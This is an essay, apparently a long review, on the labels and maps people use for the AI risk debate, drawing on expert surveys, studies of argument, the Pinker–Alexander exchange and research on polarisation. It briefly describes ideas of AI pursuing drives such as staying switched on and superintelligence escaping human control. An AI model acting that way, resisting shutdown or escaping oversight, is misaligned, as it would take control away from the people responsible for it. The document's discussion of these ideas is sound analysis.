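People with the highest risk estimates don't necessarily sound the most hopeless. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) marked a year since the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a post of the same name, in which they gave away a thousand electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but say governments can avert it by responding aggressively enough. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but thinks nothing can be done may feel much worse.

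### Field's two clusters

A label is more useful if people who share one opinion about AI also tend to share others, and Field found some evidence that they do. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two thirds of those who answered were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was doing the survey. He used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, then turned them into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

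People who trusted the off switch held an outlook that Field called "AI as a controllable tool". Those with the opposing outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tended to expect AI to develop drives of its own and to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Safety researchers mostly saw AI as an agent. Their average rating for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry.

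But many people were in neither cluster, or in both. Among respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated could agree with both, and it is hard to say whether that person is a doomer. None of the nine statements measured respondents' P(doom), so the clusters can't be matched to Bensinger's bands.

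Many of the experts didn't know the safety literature. One of its terms is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. The less familiar they were with it, the more they tended to think the risks were overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

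However, the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (the square of the correlation). The causation could also run the other way, because someone who is already worried has more reason to read about AI safety. Field gave each respondent a short passage to read, in some cases Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, and their opinions barely changed. One passage isn't much to read, but it might have had more effect if ignorance were the main obstacle.

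### The premises underneath

*Why They Disagree* examines the arguments that lead people to their conclusions about AI risk. It first appeared in December 2025, and a larger version followed in September 2026. The study used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke down each guest's remarks about AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third combined their results. The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a belief about causes or a value, and filled in premises that speakers had left unsaid. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

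The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about extinction with every pessimistic one and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted. They ignored disagreements that would disappear once the speakers had settled a more basic one. On average, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts and 11% were about values. Facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the basic disagreements.

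One of the study's examples is the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, who are near opposite ends of Bensinger's scale. Both care whether humanity goes extinct, and they agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defences improving alongside it. For example, a personal AI assistant would block another AI's attempts to manipulate its owner, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that control would require extremely complex software that never had a bug, and that people would not get a second chance if it failed. The two therefore disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, neither of which the labels "doomer" and "optimist" convey.

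People who share a label can also hold the same opinion for different reasons. Ten of the optimistic guests saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Others argued that an AI would lack the drives that make living things dangerous, because people design it and it does not evolve. Rapid progress in AI should greatly worry the first group but need not worry the second.

Disputes about jobs followed a similar pattern, and nearly half of the basic disagreements were about forecasts. Values seemed to matter more when guests argued about AI companions. Some guests doubted that a friendship with a machine could be real, even if it made people less lonely. The study included too few arguments about companions to confirm the difference.

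The study is weaker evidence about whether there are two camps, because the researchers sorted the conclusions into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral before comparing them. Podcast guests may also give reasons that sound better than the ones that persuaded them. Still, a months-long collaboration between forecasters with opposing views also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes, so the result probably isn't just a product of the podcast or the language models.

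### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander had a long public argument about AI risk. It began on 20 September, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, writing on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport". He praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity and said he had never called him names. He stood by his view that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, beginning with the AI that turns people into paperclips, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

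Pinker is right about the difference, but the word "doomer" makes it hard to maintain. A doomer is a person, so calling doomer scenarios preposterous implies that this person believes preposterous things. Alexander evidently took it that way, since he wrote "us". He also accused Pinker of promoting personal attacks, including the suggestion that people worry about AI because they are male. Pinker disputed this.

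In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow into omniscience, since any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that a later model will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument for why progress should stop just short of human level. He added that Pinker had doubted further progress several times since 2019, and that an OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

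The two men differ over what intelligence is and how far it will advance, but neither wants humanity to die out. *Why They Disagree* found much the same kind of dispute among podcast guests.

Pinker returned to the subject in a November essay. It opens with the extinction scene from AI 2027, which Alexander helped write, and puts Alexander's estimate of the risk between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in Rand's voice, gives it as 25–30%. The one-in-three figure comes from the 2023 essay in which Alexander called himself "not as much of a doomer" as some people. That is true in comparison with Yudkowsky, whose figure is nearly three times as high.

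Pinker nevertheless treated Alexander as a leading representative of the doomers. Alexander was a reasonable opponent because he is well known, argues carefully and had issued the challenge. But a reader who learned about doomers from this exchange might think one in three is an extreme estimate, or assume that Alexander wants to ban AI. According to Robbins, both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. If so, they disagree widely about the probability of doom and much less about policy.

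## Maps of the debate with more than two camps

Any two-sided picture of the AI debate puts Pinker and Alexander on opposite sides, although they may want much the same laws. It also has no good place for Timnit Gebru, who distrusts the AI companies but worries about present harms rather than extinction. Since 2023 several writers have tried to improve on this picture by adding camps or replacing them with separate questions.

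### Three factions

Schneier (2023), in a New York Times essay with Nathan Sanders, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, proposed telling the factions apart by their vocabulary. "Doomsayers" such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton talk about safety, and fear an AI that kills or enslaves everyone. "Reformers" such as Gebru talk about ethics or integrity, and worry about racist policing, hiring software that marks down women's CVs, and the low pay of Kenyan contractors who do traumatic work for OpenAI. "Warriors" talk about security and competition, and warn of terrorists or of losing an arms race with China. Schneier and Sanders thought some warriors mainly want money.

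The essay openly sides with the reformers and gives only them a complimentary name. The warriors are an odd group that includes Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, who were asking for some regulation, and the investor Reid Hoffman, who wanted to speed up AI development. Altman had signed the extinction statement four months earlier, so he would also have counted as a doomsayer by the language he used.

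*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a LessWrong post from the same year, also described three sides, though not the same three. It kept the doomers and added "boosters", such as Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, who fear that people will miss out on AI's benefits. The third side was the "realists", such as Gebru and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who fear what powerful people will do with AI.

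This scheme explains why the alliances keep changing. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks, which boosters play down. Realists and boosters agree that extinction shouldn't be a big worry now. Boosters and doomers agree that AGI may be only a few years away. In a public debate in 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI was an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell argued that it wasn't. The post's writer had trouble reconciling LeCun's and Mitchell's arguments until realizing that one was a booster and the other a realist.

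Three yes-or-no questions allow eight sets of answers, though, and the three sides cover only three of them. One reader suggested that some people expect neither fast progress nor much danger, and seldom join the debate because they find AI less important. Another pointed out that Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, say AI could be catastrophic and build it anyway. A third objected that calling one side "realist" assumes it is right. The writer had wanted short labels that wouldn't offend the people they named, and had settled on "realist" and "pragmatist" as the least bad.

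### Ethics and Alignment

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) make the fullest case against the two-sided picture in *Views on AI aren't binary*, which is about the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. They first describe the stereotypes of the two groups, which they call "Ethics" and "Alignment", and then argue against them.

The stereotypical Ethics researcher sees AI's harms as social problems, thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified, and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical Alignment researcher sees the danger as a technical problem, thinks the excitement is justified, believes competition between companies and countries limits what any developer can do, and is motivated by effective altruism.

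Bristow and colleagues think some of these differences are real. The most basic is over whether people will lose control of AI. Alignment researchers generally expect that continued progress would eventually produce agents nobody can control, while Ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Many other disagreements follow from this one, including how urgent the problem is, how drastic regulation should be, and whether someone who warns about rogue AI is speaking in good faith.

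The two groups also have different values. Alignment researchers tend to be utilitarian and aim to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. Ethics researchers give priority to people who already bear most of society's burdens. *Why They Disagree* found that values accounted for few of the basic disagreements among podcast guests, but its subject was whether extinction is likely. Values probably matter more when people decide which group's problems deserve funding.

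Ethics researchers are also more confident than Alignment researchers that developers can do something about the problems in their own field. This is surprising, because Ethics researchers study social problems, which are usually harder to solve than technical ones. Alignment researchers study technical problems, which developers are well placed to work on, but they doubt that developers will solve them.

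The two groups agree that technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously, and both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability. They support many of the same regulations, and both fear that flaws people build into AI now will be hard to remove later.

Bristow and colleagues then list nine more questions on which people disagree. These include whether intelligence is a measurable quantity, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, whether there is really a global race, and whether openly available models are dangerous. If each had a yes-or-no answer, there would be 512 combinations. The answers may partly follow the divide between Ethics and Alignment, but many people combine them in ways that fit neither stereotype. Political loyalties also cut across the divide, since people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously.

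Bristow and colleagues want views to stay mixed, because they fear that the disagreement would otherwise turn into a culture war. They argue that mixed views produce more "surprising validators", people who tell their own side that the other side is right about something. For example, an Ethics researcher might say that not all the excitement about AI is empty.

But they don't count how many people hold mixed views, and when they describe the real differences, they still write about what "Ethics" and "Alignment" think. They also withheld some references to protect individuals, which makes a few of their claims hard to check. Roytburg and Miller's finding that about half of repeat authors had used the vocabulary of both fields is better evidence that the stereotypes are wrong.

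### Tribes

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* sorts communities rather than opinions. The guide, which dates from around the end of 2025, began as a talk for new AI journalists. Justen counts a group as a tribe if its members see AI as more than a new product or a day job, hold the same core beliefs about it, feel some camaraderie, and share some infrastructure, such as annual events, funders or online forums.

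Justen describes five tribes. The AI safety tribe is split between Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle and the network around Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The two groups disagree most about Anthropic. Many in Yudkowsky's circle consider the company hypocritical for building what it warns against, while many in the Open Philanthropy network hope that a cautious company at the frontier can do the necessary research, set standards that its rivals have to match, and warn of danger in time.

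Justen uses "Bluesky AI", named after a social network popular on the left, for AI ethics researchers and a broader left-leaning opposition to AI. Members of this camp have added water use, copyright and the effect on critical thinking to the older concerns about bias. Justen thinks they are more hostile to AI products than safety advocates, who generally like technology and enjoy riding in driverless taxis.

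The other three tribes are e/acc, the Tech Right and the MAGA base. E/acc has shrunk since 2024, and the Tech Right, which includes Andreessen and David Sacks, has adopted much of its outlook. The MAGA base, led on AI by Steve Bannon, distrusts big technology companies and worries about jobs, children and religious values.

Justen leaves out several groups that others might have included. Academic computer scientists share no passionate ideology. China hawks don't form a group because nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", and people use the phrase to defend opposite policies. Some would deny China advanced chips, while the Tech Right would sell China those chips to make American technology the standard. The view that AI is a "normal" technology is influential, but nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it.

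These omissions follow from the definition. The guide can therefore help a journalist work out who knows whom and who funds what, but not which views are common. One reader nominated Catholic ethicists as an emerging tribe, and they seem to qualify because they have long-established infrastructure.

Justen discloses at the start that he works for the Tarbell Center, which Coefficient Giving funds. He is frank about his side's awkward connections, including a stake in Anthropic, worth more than $500 million, that came from Coefficient Giving's main donor. Even so, he gives AI safety a longer history than any other tribe and explains its internal quarrels with more sympathy. He also calls one tribe "Bluesky AI", a name its members didn't choose. Gebru did her research on bias at Google before Bluesky opened to the public.

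A single camp can also be split in two. Tegmark divided AI safety into people who want to race to superintelligence "safely" and people who don't want to race at all, in a post that someone shared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*. The person who shared it concluded that most of effective altruism's money and influence was on the wrong side, and no longer really identified as an effective altruist.

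### "Normal technology" and a sceptic's four groups

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to both the utopian and the dystopian picture of AI because they each treat it almost as a separate species. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were also transformative. They argue that AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, which takes several steps. A company has to turn a model into a product, users have to learn how to work with it, and organisations and laws may have to change. People can intervene at each step, so how fast models improve matters less than it seems.

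In a guide published in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they deny being sceptics and suggest that their view may already be the moderate position some readers are looking for. But they doubt that anyone can hold a view halfway between theirs and that of AI 2027. They regard the two as complete worldviews, each with its own assumptions and vocabulary, and think that mixing them risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge".

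This is still a two-sided picture, but it puts doomers and many boosters together on the side that expects superintelligence. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their economic arguments hardly overlap with their safety arguments, so someone can coherently accept one set and not the other. A person who expects AI to change the economy slowly but fears losing control of it would be halfway between the two worldviews.

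Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink*, a sceptic's post from early 2026, divides the debate into four groups. Accelerationists want superintelligence as soon as possible, and Doomers expect it to kill everyone. Skeptics want society to deal first with the harm AI is doing now, such as fake nude images and faulty facial recognition. Cheerleaders are people with large, trusting audiences who spread the Doomers' message, and the writer considers them "by far the worst". The education scholar Vanessa Andreotti's 2026 map, which has cheerleading, abstention and strategic redirection, also uses the word, but she presumably means enthusiasm for AI.

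The sceptic hints that the three groups other than the Skeptics are really one. The argument is that if superintelligence could kill everyone and nobody could enforce a worldwide ban, the only defence would be for one's own side to build it first, so fear of AI ends up helping the companies. Some people do reason this way, but Yudkowsky couldn't, because he expects a superintelligence to kill everyone whichever side builds it. The map starts with four groups but becomes another argument between the writer's side and everybody else.

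### Maps from 2026

Morris (2026), in *VET*, rates writing about AI on three scales: whether the writer thinks AI is good or bad, how well they think it works, and how fast they expect it to improve and spread. She identifies four common stories. In "Hype" and "Doom", AI is powerful and arriving fast, but it is good in the first and bad in the second. In "Denial", it is bad, works poorly and improves slowly. In "Normalcy", it is moderately useful, spreads slowly and does neither great good nor great harm.

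Morris thinks all four mislead the public. She finds it inconsistent that many Denial stories call AI ineffective and also warn that people will adopt it too quickly. But both can be true, since a company can do a lot of harm by relying on software that doesn't work.

She also criticises Normalcy for expecting slow technical progress, citing Anthropic's Mythos model, which found so many serious security flaws that the company withheld it. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that they expect slow effects on society even if the technology advances rapidly, so Mythos counts against their view only because governments and companies had to respond to it so soon.

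*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts forecasts, in effect, by whether AI will become powerful enough to overturn the political and economic order and, if so, whether anyone will be able to control it. People who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work but leave states and markets in place. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect AI to become powerful enough to overturn that order but remain controllable, and they think whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to disarm every rival easily. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect superintelligence to escape everyone's control.

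The map is useful for thinking about war, because a country that believes in dominance might do almost anything to stop a rival's AI project. It is much less useful for telling apart people who don't expect superintelligence to transform the world, because the replacement doctrine groups together optimists such as LeCun, people who predict nearly complete unemployment, and people worried about fake videos. Amadori and colleagues work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and for the company Conjecture, so they are naturally more interested in the distinctions among believers in superintelligence. They acknowledge that many experts hedge, and Amodei appears under all three doctrines.

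Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* divides the debate into five questions instead of camps: whether language models could be conscious, whether governments should regulate AI before it does harm, whether more capable models will tend to share human values, whether models can discover new explanations, and whether AI will replace workers or help them. The essay presents several people's views on each question, including those of the institute's Harry Law, who thinks models absorb human values as they learn from human writing.

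Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, presents an online tool that breaks P(doom) into parts. For a catastrophe E, and A for the possibility that AI is making it more likely,

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A).

Someone who thinks A is 60% likely, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if A is true and 5% if it isn't, gets an overall chance of 14%. Further branches cover whether the danger comes from one AI or several, and whether a single dangerous AI understands and expects the harm it causes.

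The tool can also show which disagreements matter most. In one example, two people differ by five percentage points over the danger in a world with many powerful AIs. If the first person accepted the second's figure, the first person's overall estimate would change by only 2.2 points, because they give such a world a 44% chance. Agreeing on one branch can even move two people's totals further apart, when the person who is more pessimistic overall had been less worried about that branch.

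### Where three people end up

| Map | What it sorts | Camps | Who drew it | Who would recognise themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders | People, by vocabulary and motive | 3 | Supporters of the reformers | Reformers |
| *The “public debate” about AI* | Positions | 3 | A LessWrong member | Realists, and some boosters |
| Bristow and colleagues | Beliefs | No fixed number | Two academics and an independent researcher | People with mixed views |
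| Justen | Communities and institutions | 5 | An employee of a centre with AI safety funding | Most tribes, but perhaps not "Bluesky AI" |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Worldviews | 2 | Holders of one of them | People who expect AI to spread slowly |
| Internet of Bugs | People, by message and influence | 4, or perhaps 2 | A sceptic | Skeptics and accelerationists |
| Morris | Stories about AI | 4 | A computer scientist critical of all four | Possibly believers in Normalcy |
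| Amadori and colleagues | Forecasts | 3 | Staff of ControlAI and Conjecture | Believers in extinction or dominance |
| Cosmos Institute | Beliefs | None; 5 questions | An institute for technologists | Most people it names |
| Herrington | Probabilities | None | Participants in an AI safety programme | Anyone who enters their own numbers |

Altman, Bengio and Gebru are a good test of a map because they are well known and disagree with one another. "Probably" marks a placement the mapmaker didn't make.

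| Map | Altman | Bengio | Gebru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders | Warrior | Doomsayer | Reformer |
| *The “public debate” about AI* | No clear place | Doomer | Realist |
| Bristow and colleagues | Probably neither stereotype | Probably closer to Alignment | Probably closer to Ethics |
| Justen | No tribe | AI safety | Bluesky AI |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Probably superintelligence | Probably superintelligence | Probably neither |
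| Internet of Bugs | Probably Accelerationist | Probably Doomer | Probably Skeptic |
| Morris | Hype and Doom | Doom | Denial, through a paper she co-wrote |
| Amadori and colleagues | Mainly replacement | Extinction | Absent |
| Cosmos Institute | Expects abundance and redistribution | Wants governments ready to act early | Absent |
| Herrington | Depends on his numbers | Depends on his numbers | Depends on her numbers |

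Altman's position varies the most from map to map. He has signed a warning about extinction, written essays about abundance and lobbied over regulation, all while building the technology, and each mapmaker emphasises a different one of these. Morris can put him in two places because she sorts what people write, while a mapmaker who sorts people has to choose one.

Bengio's place is steadier, but the label omits some of his concerns. A reader of the LessWrong post noted that Bengio worries about who will hold power over AI as well as about extinction, which would make him partly a realist. Gebru's position hardly changes from map to map, but people who sympathise with it call her a reformer or a realist, while someone unsympathetic gives her as an example of Denial.

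### Camps or questions?

Camps are easier to remember than a list of opinions. The LessWrong post uses a few large groups, despite the risk of oversimplifying, because it was meant to explain the debate to friends and family. Camps also reflect social and professional ties that a list of opinions would miss. People in each of Justen's tribes go to the same events and depend on the same funders, and Roytburg and Miller found that most researchers in AI safety and AI ethics collaborate within their own community.

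But membership is a poor guide to what someone believes. Field found only fairly weak links between one opinion and another. Justen asks readers not to choose a tribe and warns that a person's tribe doesn't reveal their exact beliefs, though journalists may repeat the five names without the warning.

Separate questions are more accurate, but they take time to ask and the answers are hard to summarise. The Cosmos Institute's five questions would give 32 combinations of answers even if people could only say yes or no. The institute says the answers tend to go together, but gives no figures on how closely. One of Herrington's readers wanted the tool to ask how fast AI will improve and how governments will respond, but conceded that too many questions would make it unwieldy.

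The choice of questions can also exclude people. None of the Cosmos Institute's five questions is about bias or surveillance, which is probably why Gebru is missing from its map. The Green Web Foundation's *Adoption, hype, refusal and resistance* sorts people only by whether they are enthusiastic or critical and whether they think about AI individually or collectively, so it can't distinguish someone who fears extinction from someone who objects to data centres.

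Scales also easily turn back into camps. Morris began with three scales, but merged two of them in her diagram because people who think AI is powerful usually expect it to advance quickly. The remaining two scales formed a square, and she named each corner. Herrington's tool includes preset worldviews for prominent figures. An AI estimated these from the figures' public statements, and the figures haven't endorsed them.

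Often a single policy question is enough to predict who will side with whom. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against a plan to penalise states that regulated AI. Bannon and the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren had all opposed the plan. They belong far apart on a map of tribes, but anyone could have predicted the alliance by asking them whether states should be free to regulate AI.

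## Whether the labels make the debate more hostile

Ruby feared that names like "doomer" would turn clusters of opinion into tribes, and Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting people into exclusive groups can make a conflict more destructive. If they are right, the labels help cause hostility as well as express it.

For labels to make the debate more hostile, they have to make people see camps where they would otherwise see a mixture of opinions. Seeing camps then has to make them dislike people in the other camp, and that dislike has to make them reason worse or cooperate less. Any of these effects could occur without the others.

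Even if they are all true, the overall effect might be small. Psychologists often measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Suppose that reading the word "doomer" makes people see the debate as more divided by 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose also that each further standard deviation of perceived division adds 0.3 to dislike, and each standard deviation of dislike takes 0.3 off cooperation. The word would then reduce cooperation by

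0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 standard deviations,

which nobody would notice in an ordinary conversation. The real effect could be larger, because people who follow the debate read these words hundreds of times. An insult can also annoy its target directly, without changing how anyone sees the debate.

### Do labels make people see camps?

Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment in which some people read about "doomers" and others read the same text with a neutral description in place of the label. Hoes and Gilardi varied headlines about the risks of AI, but not the names for people who worry about those risks.

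In the nearest experiment, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed participants political messages and told some that an AI had written the message and others that a human had. Almost 95% believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded them. Older people reacted somewhat more negatively to the AI label. "AI-generated" isn't an insult and doesn't place the writer in a rival group, so the result may not apply to labels like "doomer".

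A climate experiment had a similar result. *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling* tested the terms "climate change" and "climate crisis" on members of the Taiwanese public, and found no significant difference on any of 13 questions about their beliefs and engagement. Some differences appeared within gender or worldview groups, though so many comparisons would probably produce a few by chance. Labels for people might have a larger effect than these two terms, which both name a problem.

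There is older evidence that labels can divide people. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues told Bristol schoolboys that they had been sorted into two groups, supposedly by which painter they preferred. The boys awarded more money to members of their own group, even though they didn't know who those members were. This shows that people will take sides over very little, but not that they will hate the other side. The boys also had no earlier quarrel that the labels could add to or distract from.

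Insulting labels may cause more hostility than neutral ones. *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press* argues that hostility can arise when the name people give themselves doesn't match the name others give them. "Denier", for example, implies that someone knows the truth and refuses to accept it, which is not how climate sceptics would describe themselves. There is a similar mismatch between "doomer" and "AI safety advocate", but hardly any for "e/acc", which its supporters call themselves. If the argument is right, "doomer" should cause more resentment than "e/acc". However, the argument comes from social theory and an analysis of newspapers, so this is only a prediction about how people would react.

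Surveys suggest that the labels haven't yet divided the general public into camps. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analysed a survey that asked about the European Union's rules, found that many respondents held both hopeful and fearful views of AI. Among those who mainly saw AI as a risk, concerns were more closely linked and views on regulation were more political. But most of the public have probably never heard the word "decel", so their mixed opinions are weak evidence about people who read it every day. Field's respondents were specialists, and even among them the links between opinions were fairly weak.

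### Labels that follow a real division

People may also use the labels because the camps already exist. *Why They Disagree* offers some support for this in the case of extinction. It compared pairs of podcast guests, one optimistic and one pessimistic, to see how often their conclusions were incompatible. On extinction, 82% of 9,182 pairs had incompatible conclusions, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on AI companions.

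Optimists and pessimists about jobs and companions don't have to contradict each other. One guest may expect AI to create new professions while another expects it to ruin an existing one, and both may be right. The two sides are less likely to both be right about extinction, so it is unsurprising that the best-known insults in the AI debate are about extinction and that there is no equally common name for people who distrust AI companions.

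The labels may still be partly to blame, since the words people use for a real disagreement can make it nastier. But anyone who blames the labels has to show that they add hostility to the disagreement that already existed.

### Researchers who seldom work together

Among AI researchers, the best measurement is of how separate their communities are. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stay within AI safety or AI ethics. The separation looks less extreme when each community is considered on its own. About 26% of safety researchers' collaborations were with people outside their community, as were about 32% of ethics researchers'. These shares are higher than the overall 17% because a collaboration between the two communities counts for both.

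Roytburg and Miller also traced chains of co-authors, in which each person has written a paper with the next. Of all pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9% were linked by five steps or fewer. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels on the same network, the figure was 21.5%. The division therefore leaves roughly a fifth fewer pairs linked this closely than would be expected if the labels were random.

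The safety and ethics communities are connected largely through a few go-betweens, mostly because a few academics write papers with very many colleagues. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two communities, compared with 53% in the shuffled network.

Roytburg and Miller call their result a measure of "social and institutional separation" and don't claim that it measures feelings. Groups can be separate without being hostile. Researchers mostly collaborate with people who are in the same department, know the same methods and go to the same conferences, so heart surgeons and dermatologists seldom write papers together even if they get along.

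Their study also can't show whether the labels caused the separation. It combines papers from 2020 to 2025, so it doesn't compare the years before "doomer" reached the press with the years after. The terms "safety" and "ethics" also aren't insults. The same data could be used to test the causal claim if someone calculated the figures for each year and checked whether collaboration fell in 2023. But a fall could also have been due to ChatGPT, which came out at almost the same time and changed what many of these researchers worked on.

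### Does seeing camps breed dislike?

Most of the evidence on dislike itself comes from American party politics. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measures it by asking participants to choose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with a supporter of the other party and a period of thinking about their own death. The researchers adjusted the length of this period after each choice until the participant had no preference. The longer someone would think about death to avoid the conversation, the more they must have disliked the idea of having it.

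The aversion was about half as strong when the other partner was an AI trained to represent a typical supporter of the other party. The AI's opinions would have been much the same, so a large part of the aversion was to the person. Some of this may have been embarrassment, since people mind looking foolish less in front of a chatbot than in front of a stranger.

Mistaken expectations seem to contribute to the dislike. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) asked people to rate their feelings towards Republicans and Democrats from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm). As its title says, challenging what people expect of partisans reduced polarization. Someone could similarly challenge an accelerationist who thinks that all doomers are fatalists, or a doomer who thinks that all accelerationists want humanity to die out.

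But these results may not apply to the AI debate. "Republican" and "Democrat" are names that people choose for themselves, and they are tied to decades of elections, family loyalties and arguments about religion. A person with "e/acc" in their profile may have added it last year as a joke. On the other hand, the people in the AI debate are a much smaller group than a national electorate, so they are more likely to know the people they insult.

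### Polls by party

Comparing the parties is also a rough check on whether opinions about AI are sorting. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Republican concern had fallen by nine points since 2023, while Democratic concern had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and then to 51%.

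By September 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in another poll a week later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly.

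These questions differ from Pew's, so comparing the results can't show how far the parties moved apart in between. Both polls took place within two weeks of Trump's posts calling the danger a hoax, and Republicans may have been following his opinion, which was clear without the word "doomer".

Even so, most Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast. In Labow's poll, similar shares of both parties said the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, though they differed over the environment and competition with other countries. On AI, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

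Party loyalty is easier to see in people's confidence in the government. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which is enough to explain the reversal. Distrust of AI companies was almost equal between the parties in 2024 but 12 points higher among Democrats by 2026, perhaps because several company heads had become friendly with Trump.

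These results show party politics beginning to affect opinions about AI, but not that the names for camps in the debate contributed. None of the pollsters asked how people felt about doomers or accelerationists.

### Does dislike spoil the argument?

One set of experiments suggests that insults do little to make people less willing to listen. In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, Americans judged invented social media discussions about vaccination and genetically modified food, in which someone rebutted a science denier. Hostility from the person rebutting made hardly any difference to how persuasive the rebuttal was.

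This result is mildly reassuring about onlookers, since a reader with no strong opinion may be able to ignore the word "doomer" and consider the argument around it. It is weaker evidence about the person called a doomer, who has been insulted and may have to work with whoever used the word next week. The participants also knew little about the people in the discussions and would never meet them.

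Cooperation may suffer even when nobody is angry. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* points out that people's willingness to act depends on what they expect others to do. If campaigners assume climate sceptics will never respond, they may stop trying to involve them. Similarly, someone at an AI company who believes every safety advocate wants to shut the company down has little reason to ask one for advice. Labels could plausibly reduce cooperation in this way, since they let people form such expectations quickly, but this is still only a hypothesis.

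The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* is the closest thing to a test among people who disagree about AI. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together eleven people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and eleven who weren't. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by other effective altruists.

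For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31 hours.

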